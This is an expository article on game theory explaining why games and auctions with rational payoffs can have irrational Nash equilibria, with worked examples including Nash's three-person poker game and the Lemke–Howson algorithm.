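# Irrational equilibria in games and auctions with rational inputs

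## What does it mean for a game with rational payoffs to have an irrational equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly a randomised one, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Some games have an equilibrium only if players randomise, and the equilibrium then consists of probabilities. It is irrational if at least one of those probabilities is irrational, meaning it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. This can happen even when all the payoffs are small whole numbers. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, give an example with three players, two actions each, and 24 payoffs that are all 0, 1 or 2. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the players take their first action with probabilities (7 − √13)/6, (7 + √13)/18 and (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.566, 0.589 and 0.303.

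"Irrational" describes these numbers, not the players' behaviour. Each player in the example is rational in the economist's sense, maximising expected payoff given what the other two do.

### Tables, mixed strategies and indifference

A finite game in table form (also called "normal form" or "strategic form") has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. When outcomes are random, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

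The following two-player game comes from Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*. Each cell shows the row player's payoff first.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, −3 | −4, 4 |
| **b** | −5, 5 | 3, −4 |

At (a, α) the column player prefers to switch to β, at (a, β) the row player prefers to switch to b, at (b, β) the column player prefers to switch to α, and at (b, α) the row player prefers to switch to a. No cell is therefore an equilibrium, and both players must randomise. Let the row player choose a with probability p and the column player choose α with probability q. Action a earns the row player 5q − 4(1 − q) = 9q − 4, and action b earns −5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 8q. The row player mixes only if these are equal, since otherwise one action would be strictly better, so q = 7/17. For the column player, α earns 5 − 8p and β earns 8p − 4, so p = 9/16. This is the only equilibrium, with expected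 payoffs of −5/17 for the row player and 1/2 for the column player.

Each player's probabilities come from the other player's payoffs, which often confuses newcomers. The row player's probability of 9/16 does not depend on the row player's own payoffs, because it is the probability that makes the column player indifferent.

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability, and a strategy is fully mixed if its support contains every action. The indifference condition is the equation that sets the expected payoffs of all actions in a support equal. Von Stengel (2021) states in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* that a mixed strategy is a best response if and only if every action in its support earns the maximum payoff available against the opponents' strategies. This holds because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of its actions'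 payoffs, which equals the maximum exactly when every action with positive weight earns the maximum.

In an equilibrium, the actions a player mixes must have equal expected payoffs, and no other action can pay more. In one of von Stengel's examples, the row player has three actions, whose expected payoffs are 3, 7/2 and 3 when the column player mixes half and half. The first and third actions tie, but the row player would do better with the second. Finding an equilibrium by hand therefore means guessing the supports, solving the indifference conditions, and checking that the solutions are valid probabilities and that no action outside a support pays more.

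### Nash's existence theorem

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The proof uses a rule for adjusting strategies. An action's gain is the amount by which its payoff exceeds the player's current expected payoff, or zero if its payoff is no higher. The rule adds each action's gain to its probability, then divides the result by one plus the sum of that player's gains so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

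At an equilibrium every gain is zero, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the rule changes nothing. Each player uses at least one action that earns no more than the player's average, so that action's gain is zero. Its probability stays the same only if the divisor is 1, which requires all of the player's gains to be zero. The equilibria are therefore exactly the points that the rule does not move. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. The players' sets of mixed strategies together form such a set and the adjustment rule is continuous, so an equilibrium exists.

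This argument gives no formula for the equilibrium, and the adjustment rule is not a method for reaching it. Suppose both players in the game above start by mixing half and half. The row player's a earns 1/2, which is 3/4 more than the average of −1/4, so the rule raises p from 1/2 to 5/7. The column player's α earns 1/2 more than the average, so the rule raises q from 1/2 to 2/3. The equilibrium value of q is 7/17, about 0.41, so this step moves q further from it.

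Brouwer's theorem does not imply that the equilibrium consists of fractions, even though the rule turns fractions into fractions whenever the payoffs are fractions. The simpler function f(x) = (x + 2)/(x + 1) also turns fractions into fractions, and it maps the interval from 1 to 2 into itself. Starting at 1, it produces 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, and so on, all of them fractions. But a fixed point of f must satisfy x² + x = x + 2, so x² = 2, and the only fixed point in the interval is √2. The theorem guarantees a fixed point among all the real numbers in the interval, but there may be none among the fractions.

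### Rational numbers, algebraic numbers and bits

A rational number is a quotient of two whole numbers; √2, √13 and π are irrational. An algebraic number is a root of some nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Every rational number is algebraic (7/17 is the root of 17y − 7). Some irrational numbers are too, such as √2, a root of y² − 2, and the third probability in the three-player example, (√13 − 3)/2, a root of y² + 3y − 1. However, π is not algebraic.

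This matters because an algebraic number has an exact finite description even when it is irrational. For example, "the root of y² + 3y − 1 between 0 and 1" describes exactly one number. An irrational probability of this kind can therefore be specified exactly, even though it can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers.

A computer can store a fraction as a pair of whole numbers, its numerator and denominator. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, give a precise version of the usual convention for counting the bits this takes. A whole number k takes 1 + ⌈log₂(|k| + 1)⌉ bits, where the brackets mean rounding up and the extra 1 is for the sign, and a fraction takes the bits of its numerator plus those of its denominator. The probability 7/17 therefore takes 4 + 6 = 10 bits. Arithmetic on such pairs is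 exact, since the sum of p/q and p′/q′ is the pair (pq′ + p′q, qq′), but the numbers get longer. If the program never cancels common factors, the sum of 7/17 and 10/17 is stored as 289/289, which equals 1 but takes 20 bits. The pair (1, 3) stores 1/3 exactly, which ordinary floating-point numbers cannot do because they keep a fixed number of binary digits and the binary expansion of 1/3, 0.010101…, never ends.

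The size of an input is the number of bits needed to write it down. The eight payoffs of the two-by-two game above take 30 bits. A payoff of one million takes only 21 bits, and doubling it adds one more. A procedure whose running time is proportional to the payoff therefore takes twice as long with each added bit, which computer scientists consider slow. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the number of input bits.

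"Rational input" means that all payoffs, values, bids, budgets and probabilities in the description of a game are fractions written in binary. Some such restriction is unavoidable because, as Ianovski (2017) points out in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, there are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols, so no system for writing games down can cover every game with real-valued payoffs. A plain payoff table is enough for games with rational payoffs.

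### Some equilibria, or every equilibrium

A game can have an irrational equilibrium and still pose no difficulty for a computer, because it may also have a rational one. Another of Nash's small examples shows this. The row player receives 1 if the column player chooses α and 0 otherwise, and the column player receives 1 if the row player chooses a and 0 otherwise. Neither can affect their own payoff, so every pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the row player chooses a with probability √2/2 and the column player chooses α with probability π/4, which is not even algebraic. But the pair (a, α), played with certainty, is also an equilibrium, and a program asked for an equilibrium can return that one.

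Ianovski shows that a two-player game with rational payoffs has an irrational equilibrium exactly when it has infinitely many equilibria. The first game above has a single equilibrium, given by 9/16 and 7/17, so it has no irrational equilibria.

*On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) therefore treats "does this game have an irrational equilibrium?" and "does this game have a rational equilibrium?" as separate problems. The game in which nobody affects their own payoff has both kinds of equilibrium, while the three-player game with payoffs 0, 1 and 2 has only irrational ones. Since an equilibrium always exists, a game with no rational equilibrium must have an irrational one, and these are the only games where no equilibrium can be written exactly in fractions. Such games have been known since the start of the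 theory, as Nash's paper includes a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium involves √321.

In an intermediate case, a game has rational equilibria, but the equilibrium with the largest total payoff is irrational. *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* gives an example with whole-number payoffs and three players, U, V and W, arranged in a line so that each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. V mixes half and half in every equilibrium, while U can use any probability u, which determines W's probability. The game therefore has a continuum of equilibria, including a rational one for every rational u. The total payoff is largest when u = √5 − 2, about 0.236, and W's probability is (5 − √5)/5, about 0.553.

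### Auctions as games

An auction is also a game, but the players do not know each other's payoffs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, describes the two sealed-bid rules that matter here. The highest bidder wins under both rules, paying their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Bidders have private values if each knows what the item is worth to them and would not change that value after learning what it is worth to someone else.

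The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that under the second-price rule, a bidder with a private value can do no better than to bid exactly that value, whatever the others do. Bidding less changes the outcome only when the bidder loses an item they could have bought for less than its value, and bidding more changes it only when the bidder wins at a price above that value. A bidder whose value is a fraction therefore bids a fraction, without solving an equation. Under the first-price rule, a lower bid means paying less but also having a smaller chance of winning, and the best bid depends on how the others bid.

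*On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) sets up the model in which this becomes a computational problem. There is one item, values lie between 0 and 1, and the allowed bids form a finite set that includes 0. Bidders who tie for the highest bid win with equal probability. Each bidder has beliefs about the others, given by a probability distribution over each rival's value. A strategy is a function from values to bids. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per bidder, in which each bidder's prescribed bid at every possible value earns at least as much in expectation as any other allowed bid.

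When higher values go with higher bids, a computer can store a bidder's strategy by its jump points, the values at which the bidder switches from one allowed bid to the next. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) represents strategies this way. It also remarks that the classic existence proofs for this model, which use fixed-point theorems as Nash's does, give no real help in designing an algorithm.

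For example, suppose two bidders each believe the other's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the only allowed bids are 0 and 1/4. Suppose also that both bid 0 when their value is below a jump point s and 1/4 when it is above. A bidder with value v who bids 0 ties with probability s and wins half of the ties, so the expected payoff is vs/2. A bid of 1/4 wins outright with probability s and wins half the time otherwise, so the expected payoff is (v − 1/4)(1 + s)/2. A bidder at the jump point, where v = s, must be indifferent between the two bids, so s² = (s − 1/4)(1 + s). The squares cancel, leaving s = 1/3. This is the same indifference condition as in a table game, except that it determines a threshold instead of a probability. Because the allowed bids are all rational, any irrational number in an equilibrium of this kind of auction is a jump point.

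## Why does every two-player game have a rational equilibrium?

With two players, the expected payoff of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by the probability that the opponent makes the matching choice. This sum is a linear function of the opponent's probabilities because no unknown probability multiplies another. With three players, each payoff is multiplied by a product of two opponents' probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions become polynomial equations. Orzech and Rinard point out that these equations may have no rational solution.

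In an equilibrium, each action must either have probability zero or earn the maximum payoff. This either-or requirement makes the equilibrium conditions nonlinear, even though the payoffs are linear. Fixing the supports determines which condition applies to each action, and the remaining conditions are linear.

### The support argument

Let X be the row player's support, Y the column player's support, and u the row player's payoff. The column player's probabilities must satisfy the following conditions.

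- They add up to 1, are zero outside Y, and are not negative inside Y.
- Every row in X earns exactly u.
- No row outside X earns more than u.

The row player's probabilities satisfy a matching list of conditions, with the column player's payoffs as coefficients. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) write out both lists in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* and note that any solution to them is an equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so the conditions have a solution for at least one pair of supports.

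It remains to show that a system of linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients has a rational solution whenever it has any. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the solutions form a bounded region with flat sides, and such a region has corners. At a corner, enough of the conditions hold as equations to leave only one possible point. Solving those equations by elimination takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which give rational results from rational numbers, so every corner is a rational solution.

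The following game shows the procedure. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 3, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose first that both players use all three actions. Then the three rows must earn the same payoff. The only weights on L, C and R that add up to 1 and make the rows earn the same are 1, 2 and −2. These are not probabilities, so no equilibrium has both players using all three actions.

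Now suppose the row player uses T and M and the column player uses L and C. If the column player plays L with probability y, then T earns 5y + (1 − y) and M earns y + 4(1 − y). These are equal when y = 3/7, and both actions then earn 19/7. Action B would earn only 17/7. If the row player plays T with probability x, then L earns the column player 4(1 − x) and C earns 2x + (1 − x). These are equal when x = 3/5, and both actions then earn 8/5. Action R would earn only 7/5. All the conditions hold, and this is the game's only equilibrium.

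### How long the fractions can be

Cramer's rule gives each unknown in a linear system as a ratio of two determinants. In the example, the column player's probabilities and u solve 5y₁ + y₂ − u = 0, y₁ + 4y₂ − u = 0 and y₁ + y₂ = 1. The determinant of the coefficients is 7, which is the denominator of both y₁ = 3/7 and u = 19/7.

The same rule limits the denominators in any two-player game. We can assume the payoffs are whole numbers between −M and M, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a common denominator doesn't change the equilibria. At a corner where the column player uses k actions, k + 1 equations determine the k probabilities and u. The first k equations each set one row's payoff equal to u, and the last makes the probabilities add up to 1. The determinant of this system is a sum of at most k · k! nonzero products, each containing at most k − 1 payoffs, so its absolute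 value is at most k · k! · M^(k−1).

For the example, with k = 2 and M = 5, the bound is 20. For a game with ten actions per player and payoffs of up to 100, it is about 3.6 × 10²⁵. That game therefore has an equilibrium made up of fractions whose denominators have at most 85 binary digits. In general, the number of digits grows roughly as k times the length of a payoff plus a term of order k log k, so every two-player game has an equilibrium that takes little more space to write down than the game itself.

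An equilibrium that is short to write down can still be hard to find. One method is to try every pair of supports, but the number of pairs roughly doubles with each action added for either player. A game with 20 actions per player has about 10¹² pairs.

### The Lemke-Howson algorithm

In 1964, Lemke and Howson published a different method, which follows a path from corner to corner until it reaches an equilibrium, without guessing supports. Nash's two-by-two game from the previous section, whose equilibrium probabilities are 9/16 and 7/17, is small enough to show the whole path.

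Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the equilibria, so add 6 to the row player's and 5 to the column player's to make them all positive. Then replace the probabilities with weights, which need not add up to 1, and require that no action earn more than 1 against them:

- α earns 2x_a + 10x_b ≤ 1, and β earns 9x_a + x_b ≤ 1.
- a earns 11y_α + 2y_β ≤ 1, and b earns y_α + 9y_β ≤ 1.

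An action is settled if its weight is zero or its payoff is exactly 1. If all four actions are settled and each player has at least one positive weight, each player uses only best responses. Dividing each player's weights by their sum gives an equilibrium.

The algorithm starts with all weights at zero. Every action is settled, but there are no strategies yet. It then picks one action, here a, and raises its weight until some payoff reaches 1.

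| Step | Weight raised | Payoff that reaches 1 | (x_a, x_b) | (y_α, y_β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x_a | β | (1/9, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | y_β | b | (1/9, 0) | (0, 1/9) |
| 3 | x_b | α | (9/88, 7/88) | (0, 1/9) |
| 4 | y_α | a | (9/88, 7/88) | (7/97, 10/97) |

After step 1, β is settled twice, because its weight is zero and its payoff is 1. Step 2 can therefore raise its weight without unsettling it. That settles b twice, so step 3 raises x_b, and x_a has to fall slightly to keep β's payoff at 1. Step 4 follows the same rule and brings the payoff of a to 1, which settles the last unsettled action. Dividing each pair of weights by its sum turns 9/88 and 7/88 into the probabilities 9/16 and 7/16, and 7/97 and 10/97 into 7/17 and 10/17.

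Each stop is a point where two lines with rational coefficients cross, so its coordinates are rational. The path also never returns to an earlier stop. At each stop before the end, exactly one action is settled twice, and the path can leave by releasing either that action's weight or its payoff. One of these leads back and the other leads forward, so returning to an earlier stop would require a third way into it. There are finitely many corners, so the path must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium. Ties between payoffs need an extra rule. This proves, without using Brouwer's theorem, that every two-player game with rational payoffs has a rational equilibrium.

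Von Stengel describes a version of the method that uses only whole numbers until the end. These numbers are all determinants of payoffs, like the 88 and 97 above, so Cramer's rule also limits how long they become. The number of steps can still be very large. In *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, Savani constructs games on which the path is exponentially long in the number of actions, even with the best choice of starting action. Other methods face a similar difficulty, because Chen, Deng and Teng show that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for PPAD, a class for which no efficient algorithm is known.

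### When two-player games have irrational equilibria

A two-player game with rational payoffs can also have irrational equilibria alongside the rational ones. If the row player in Nash's game gets a third action a′ with the same payoffs as a for both players, only the total probability of a and a′ matters to the column player, and in equilibrium it must be 9/16. The row player can divide this total in any way, so there is an equilibrium in which the row player plays a with probability √2/4 (about 0.354) and a′ with the remaining probability (about 0.209).

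Ianovski proves that a two-player game with rational payoffs has irrational equilibria exactly when it has infinitely many equilibria. The proof starts from the fact that, for each pair of supports, the game has zero, one, or infinitely many equilibria. If two equilibria have the same supports, they satisfy the same linear conditions, so every point on the line segment between them is also an equilibrium.

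A two-player game with rational payoffs has an irrational equilibrium exactly when it has infinitely many equilibria. Suppose a game has infinitely many equilibria. There are finitely many pairs of supports, so some pair has more than one equilibrium and hence a whole segment of them. At least one probability changes continuously along the segment, so it passes through irrational values. Conversely, suppose a game has an irrational equilibrium. If it were the only one with its supports, it would be the unique solution of a linear system with rational coefficients, so it would be rational. There must therefore be others with the same supports, and hence infinitely many.

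Every irrational equilibrium also has rational equilibria arbitrarily close to it. The conditions that hold with equality at the irrational equilibrium form a system of linear equations. Elimination expresses some of the unknowns as linear functions, with rational coefficients, of the rest, which are free. Changing each free unknown to a nearby rational number makes the others rational too. The remaining conditions are strict inequalities, so they still hold if the changes are small enough. In the example, changing √2/4 to 7/20 gives a′ a probability of 17/80, and the result is a rational equilibrium with the same supports.

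A computer can also describe the infinite set of equilibria exactly, here as the segment between two rational equilibria, one that never uses a and one that never uses a′. Von Stengel describes how to list all the equilibria of a two-player game in this way, from finitely many rational corners. Randomly drawn payoffs produce games like this with probability zero, but Ianovski remarks that they occur too often in practice to ignore.

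### Many players in pairwise games

The argument depends on linearity, which some games keep with any number of players. In a polymatrix game, every pair of players plays a two-player game. Each player chooses one action for all of their games and receives the sum of the payoffs. The expected payoff of an action is then a sum of terms that each involve one opponent's probabilities, so it contains no products of different opponents' probabilities.

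For example, suppose three players each choose In or Out. Out earns 1/2 in each pairwise game, or 1 in total. In earns player 1 a payoff of 2 if player 2 is in, plus 1 if player 3 is in. It earns player 2 a payoff of 1 if player 1 is in, plus 3 if player 3 is in. And it earns player 3 a payoff of 2 if player 1 is in, plus 1 if player 2 is in. If the players choose In with probabilities p, q and r, the indifference conditions are

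2q + r = 1, p + 3r = 1, 2p + q = 1.

The solution is p = 4/13, q = 5/13 and r = 3/13. Everyone choosing In and everyone choosing Out are also equilibria. If player 1 instead earned 3 only when both other players chose In, the first condition would contain the product qr, and the argument would fail.

In a polymatrix game, fixing the supports of all the players leaves one linear system for all the probabilities, and its corners are rational as before. The argument about infinitely many equilibria also applies. *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games* (Howson, 1972) extended the path-following method to these games, which gives a constructive proof that an equilibrium exists.

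Polymatrix games also have short descriptions. *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (2012) explains that a 2n-by-2n matrix of fractions is enough to describe a game with n players and two actions each. For 20 players, the matrix has 1,600 entries, while an ordinary payoff table has about 21 million.

*PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) extends the result well beyond polymatrix games. It obtains equilibria as fixed points of piecewise-linear functions, a method that covers a wide class of games as well as certain markets and second-price auctions with budgets.

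### Correlated equilibrium

Another way to restore linearity is to change the equilibrium concept. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying when the others obey.

The unknowns are now the probabilities of whole combinations of actions, of which there are eight for three players with two actions each. For every player, every recommended action and every alternative to it, there is one condition that switching to the alternative must not raise the player's average payoff over the combinations that contain the recommendation. Each term in the condition is a known fraction, the payoff difference, multiplied by a single unknown, so the condition is linear for any number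 of players. The three-player case has six such conditions, and the probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

This system always has a solution, because a Nash equilibrium provides one. If the mediator draws each player's action independently from that player's equilibrium strategy, a recommendation reveals nothing about the other players' actions, so nobody gains by disobeying. A linear system with rational coefficients that has a solution also has a rational solution, so every game with rational payoffs has a rational correlated equilibrium.

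This includes Orzech and Rinard's three-player game, whose only Nash equilibrium involves √13. The mediator chooses one of these three combinations, each with probability 1/3.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | first | 0, 0, 2 |
| second | first | second | 0, 1, 1 |
| second | second | first | 1, 1, 0 |

All six conditions hold because no player gains by switching. If player 1 is told "second", the other two are equally likely to be playing (first, second) or (second, first), so obeying and switching both earn 1/2 on average. If told "first", player 1 earns 0 either way. Player 2, if told "first", earns 1/2 on average either way. Player 3, if told "first", earns 1 on average by obeying and 1/2 by switching. If told "second", players 2 and 3 each earn 1 by obeying and 0 by switching.

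The irrational Nash equilibrium satisfies the same six conditions. It is irrational because the players must also randomise independently, so the probability of each combination must be a product of three numbers. A correlated equilibrium does not require independence.

Because the conditions are linear, maximising a linear objective such as the players' total payoff subject to them is a linear program. Its maximum occurs at a rational corner, so the best correlated equilibrium is also rational, unlike the best Nash equilibrium of the game with three players in a line, which involves √5.

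The linear program has one unknown per combination, so its size is at most polynomial in the size of the payoff table. For games with much shorter descriptions, such as polymatrix games, it can be exponentially larger than the input. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden that an efficient algorithm still finds a correlated equilibrium if expected payoffs can be computed efficiently.

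In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the payoffs of all the players always add up to zero. Cai, Candogan and colleagues prove in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that linear programming finds Nash equilibria of these games efficiently. They also study coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to follow a recommendation before they hear it. They show that if each player in these games keeps the same probabilities as in a coarse correlated equilibrium but randomizes independently, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

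## How can a third player make every equilibrium irrational?

With three players, the indifference conditions contain products of two opponents' probabilities, and solving them can require a square root.

Suppose three people each decide whether to enter a market. Staying out pays 1/2. Entering pays 1 if no one else enters and 0 otherwise. If all three enter with the same probability p, an entrant is alone with probability (1 − p)². In a mixed equilibrium, entering and staying out must have the same expected payoff, so (1 − p)² = 1/2 and p = 1 − √2/2, or about 0.293. This equilibrium is irrational, but the game also has rational ones, in which one person enters for certain and the other two stay out. A game with only irrational equilibria must exclude rational equilibria like these.

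### A game whose only equilibrium involves √13

Every equilibrium is irrational in the three-player game by Orzech and Rinard, which has payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 plays first | Player 3 plays second |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 0, 0, 2 | 1, c, 0 |
| first | second | 0, 1, 0 | 0, c, 1 |
| second | first | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
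| second | second | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

The letter c stands for 0, 1 or 2. Player 2 receives c from either action in those two cells, so the value of c doesn't affect which action is better.

Let xᵢ be the probability that player i chooses their first action, and let fᵢ be how much more that action pays them than their second, for i = 1, 2, 3.

- Player 1 gains 1 by playing first if player 2 plays first and player 3 plays second, and loses 1 if player 2 plays second. So f₁ = x₂(1 − x₃) − (1 − x₂) = −x₂x₃ + 2x₂ − 1.
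- Player 2 gains 1 by playing first if both opponents play second, and loses 1 if player 3 plays first. So f₂ = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₃) − x₃ = x₁x₃ − x₁ − 2x₃ + 1.
- Player 3 gains 2 by playing first if both opponents play first, and loses 1 otherwise. So f₃ = 2x₁x₂ − (1 − x₁x₂) = 3x₁x₂ − 1.

In an equilibrium, a player with a positive difference plays first, a player with a negative difference plays second, and a player randomises only if the difference is zero. None of the six cases in which some player does not randomise gives an equilibrium.

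- **x₁ = 0.** Then f₃ = −1, so x₃ = 0. This makes f₂ = 1, so x₂ = 1. But then f₁ = 1, and player 1 prefers to play first.
- **x₁ = 1.** Then f₂ = −x₃. If x₃ were positive, player 2 would play second, which would make f₃ = −1 and force x₃ to be 0. So x₃ = 0, which requires 3x₂ − 1 ≤ 0, or x₂ ≤ 1/3. But then f₁ = 2x₂ − 1 is negative, and player 1 prefers to play second.
- **x₂ = 0.** Then f₁ = −1, so x₁ = 0, which is impossible.
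- **x₂ = 1.** Then f₁ = 1 − x₃. Player 1 must randomise, so x₃ = 1. But then f₂ = −1, and player 2 prefers to play second.
- **x₃ = 0.** Then f₂ = 1 − x₁. Player 2 must randomise, so x₁ = 1, which is impossible.
- **x₃ = 1.** Then f₁ = x₂ − 1. Player 1 must randomise, so x₂ = 1, which is impossible.

Every equilibrium is therefore fully mixed, and all three differences are zero. The condition f₁ = 0 gives x₂ = 1/(2 − x₃), and f₃ = 0 then gives x₁ = 1/(3x₂) = (2 − x₃)/3. Substituting this into f₂ = 0 gives

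(2 − x₃)(x₃ − 1)/3 = 2x₃ − 1, or x₃² + 3x₃ − 1 = 0.

One root is negative, so x₃ must be the other, (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303. The other probabilities are x₁ = (7 − √13)/6, about 0.566, and x₂ = (7 + √13)/18, about 0.589. The equation has no rational solution, because any rational root would have to be 1 or −1, and neither works. Player 3's expected payoff, 2x₁x₂, is nevertheless rational and equals 2/3.

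The result does not depend on a careful choice of payoffs. Replace the 2 in the table with any number k greater than 1. The same steps show that the game still has only one equilibrium, with

x₃² + (2k − 1)x₃ − (k − 1) = 0.

The solution contains √(4k² − 3). If k is a whole number greater than 1, 4k² − 3 lies strictly between the consecutive squares (2k − 1)² and (2k)², so its square root is irrational and so is the equilibrium. Some fractional values of k give a rational equilibrium. For example, when k = 13/8, the square root is 11/4 and the probabilities are 2/3, 4/7 and 1/4. Products of unknowns make irrational equilibria possible, but one occurs here only if 4k² − 3 is not the square of a rational number.

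### Why square roots are enough when each player has two actions

Orzech and Rinard also prove that every three-player game with two actions each and whole-number payoffs has an equilibrium that needs only fractions and square roots. An example from the documentation of Gambit, a software package for computing equilibria, shows the main step. Gambit's *Three-player game with a unique Nash solution in irrational strategies* has these payoffs:

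| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 plays A | Player 3 plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 3, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Top | Right | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 3 |

Let t, l and r be the probabilities of Top, Left and A. Player 1 is indifferent when l(1 + 2r) = (1 − l)(2 − r), and player 2 is indifferent when (1 − t)(3 − 2r) = t(1 + r). For any given r, each condition is a linear equation in one unknown, with the solutions

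l = (2 − r)/(3 + r) and t = (3 − 2r)/(4 − r).

Player 3 is indifferent when 2tl = 3(1 − t)(1 − l). Substituting for t and l and clearing the denominators gives 2(3 − 2r)(2 − r) = 3(1 + r)(1 + 2r), which simplifies to 2r² + 23r − 9 = 0. So r = (√601 − 23)/4, or about 0.379, and the probabilities of Top and Left are about 0.619 and 0.480.

The same steps work for any fully mixed equilibrium of such a game, apart from some degenerate cases. Every payoff difference has the form Ayz + By + Cz + D, where y and z are the opponents' probabilities. Two of the indifference conditions give two of the probabilities as ratios of linear functions of the third. Substituting these into the last condition gives a quadratic equation with rational coefficients. All three probabilities contain the same square root, as in the √13 game.

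In the degenerate cases, where a denominator is zero or the final equation holds for every value, the players can use rational probabilities. They can also do so if the game has an equilibrium in which at least one player does not randomise, because the other players' indifference conditions are then linear. *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities* (Orzech and Rinard, 2026) shows that with four players the probabilities can be algebraic numbers of degree 9, so they are no longer limited to square roots.

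### Three-person poker

The best-known early example is a simplified poker game that Nash solved in 1951 to illustrate the theory. Nash and Shapley analyse it for different stakes in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*.

The deck is large and contains equally many High and Low cards. Each player pays an ante a and receives one card. Player 1 may open with a bet of b or pass. If player 1 passes, player 2 has the same choice, and if player 2 also passes, player 3 has it too. Once someone opens, each of the other two must either call, by also betting b, or fold and lose the ante. If all three pass, they take back their antes. Otherwise, the player with the highest card among those who bet wins the pot, and tied winners share it equally.

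The players have 81, 100 and 256 pure strategies, so a payoff table would have about two million cells. Nash and Shapley avoid the table by working with the probability of betting in each situation. Each player can face eight situations, which leaves 24 unknowns. Suppose that the ante and the bet are equal. Comparing strategies and ruling out cases by contradiction then settles 20 of the unknowns. Players never fold a High card or call with a Low one, player 1 never opens with Low, and player 3 always opens with High. The remaining four are strictly between 0 and 1:

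| Decision | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|
| Player 1 opens with High | 0.308 |
| Player 2 opens with High | 0.826 |
| Player 2 opens with Low | 0.044 |
| Player 3 opens with Low | 0.635 |

The first of these is (21 − √321)/10. To see where the square root comes from, call this probability α, let η be the probability that player 3 opens with Low (a bluff), and set the ante and the bet to 1. Suppose player 1 has passed and player 2 must choose. Player 1 always passes with Low and passes with High with probability 1 − α, so these hands have weights 1 and 1 − α. Player 3's two possible hands have equal weight. Player 2's payoffs, added up with these weights, have the following totals.

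| Player 2's card | Opening | Passing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4α − 4 | −(2 − α)(1 + η) |
| High | 3 − α/2 | 1/2 + η(4 − α) |

With Low, for example, opening wins both other antes if both opponents hold Low and loses 2 otherwise. The total is therefore 2 − 2(1 + 2(1 − α)) = 4α − 4. Passing loses the ante whenever player 3 opens. With High, player 2 can pass to trap player 3. If player 3 bluffs, player 2 calls and wins 3 when player 1 holds Low, or 1 when player 1 holds High and shares the pot.

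Player 2 randomises with both cards, so opening and passing must be equally good in both rows. The first row gives η = (2 − 3α)/(2 − α), and the second gives η = (5 − α)/(8 − 2α). Setting these equal gives 5α² − 21α + 6 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is (21 − √321)/10.

In Nash's version, every ante and bet is two chips. On average, player 1 loses 0.147 chips per hand, player 2 loses 0.096, and player 3 gains 0.243. Nash and Shapley attribute player 3's advantage to being able to pass and end the hand without losing the ante.

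The square root changes with the stakes. If the ante is less than about 0.7058 times the bet, player 2 never bluffs, and players 1 and 2 both open with High with the same probability α. When player 3 holds Low and both opponents have passed, a bluff wins 2a if both hold Low, which has weight 1 out of a total of (2 − α)², and loses a + b otherwise. Player 3 is therefore indifferent when 2a = (a + b)((2 − α)² − 1), which gives

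α = 2 − √((3a + b)/(a + b)).

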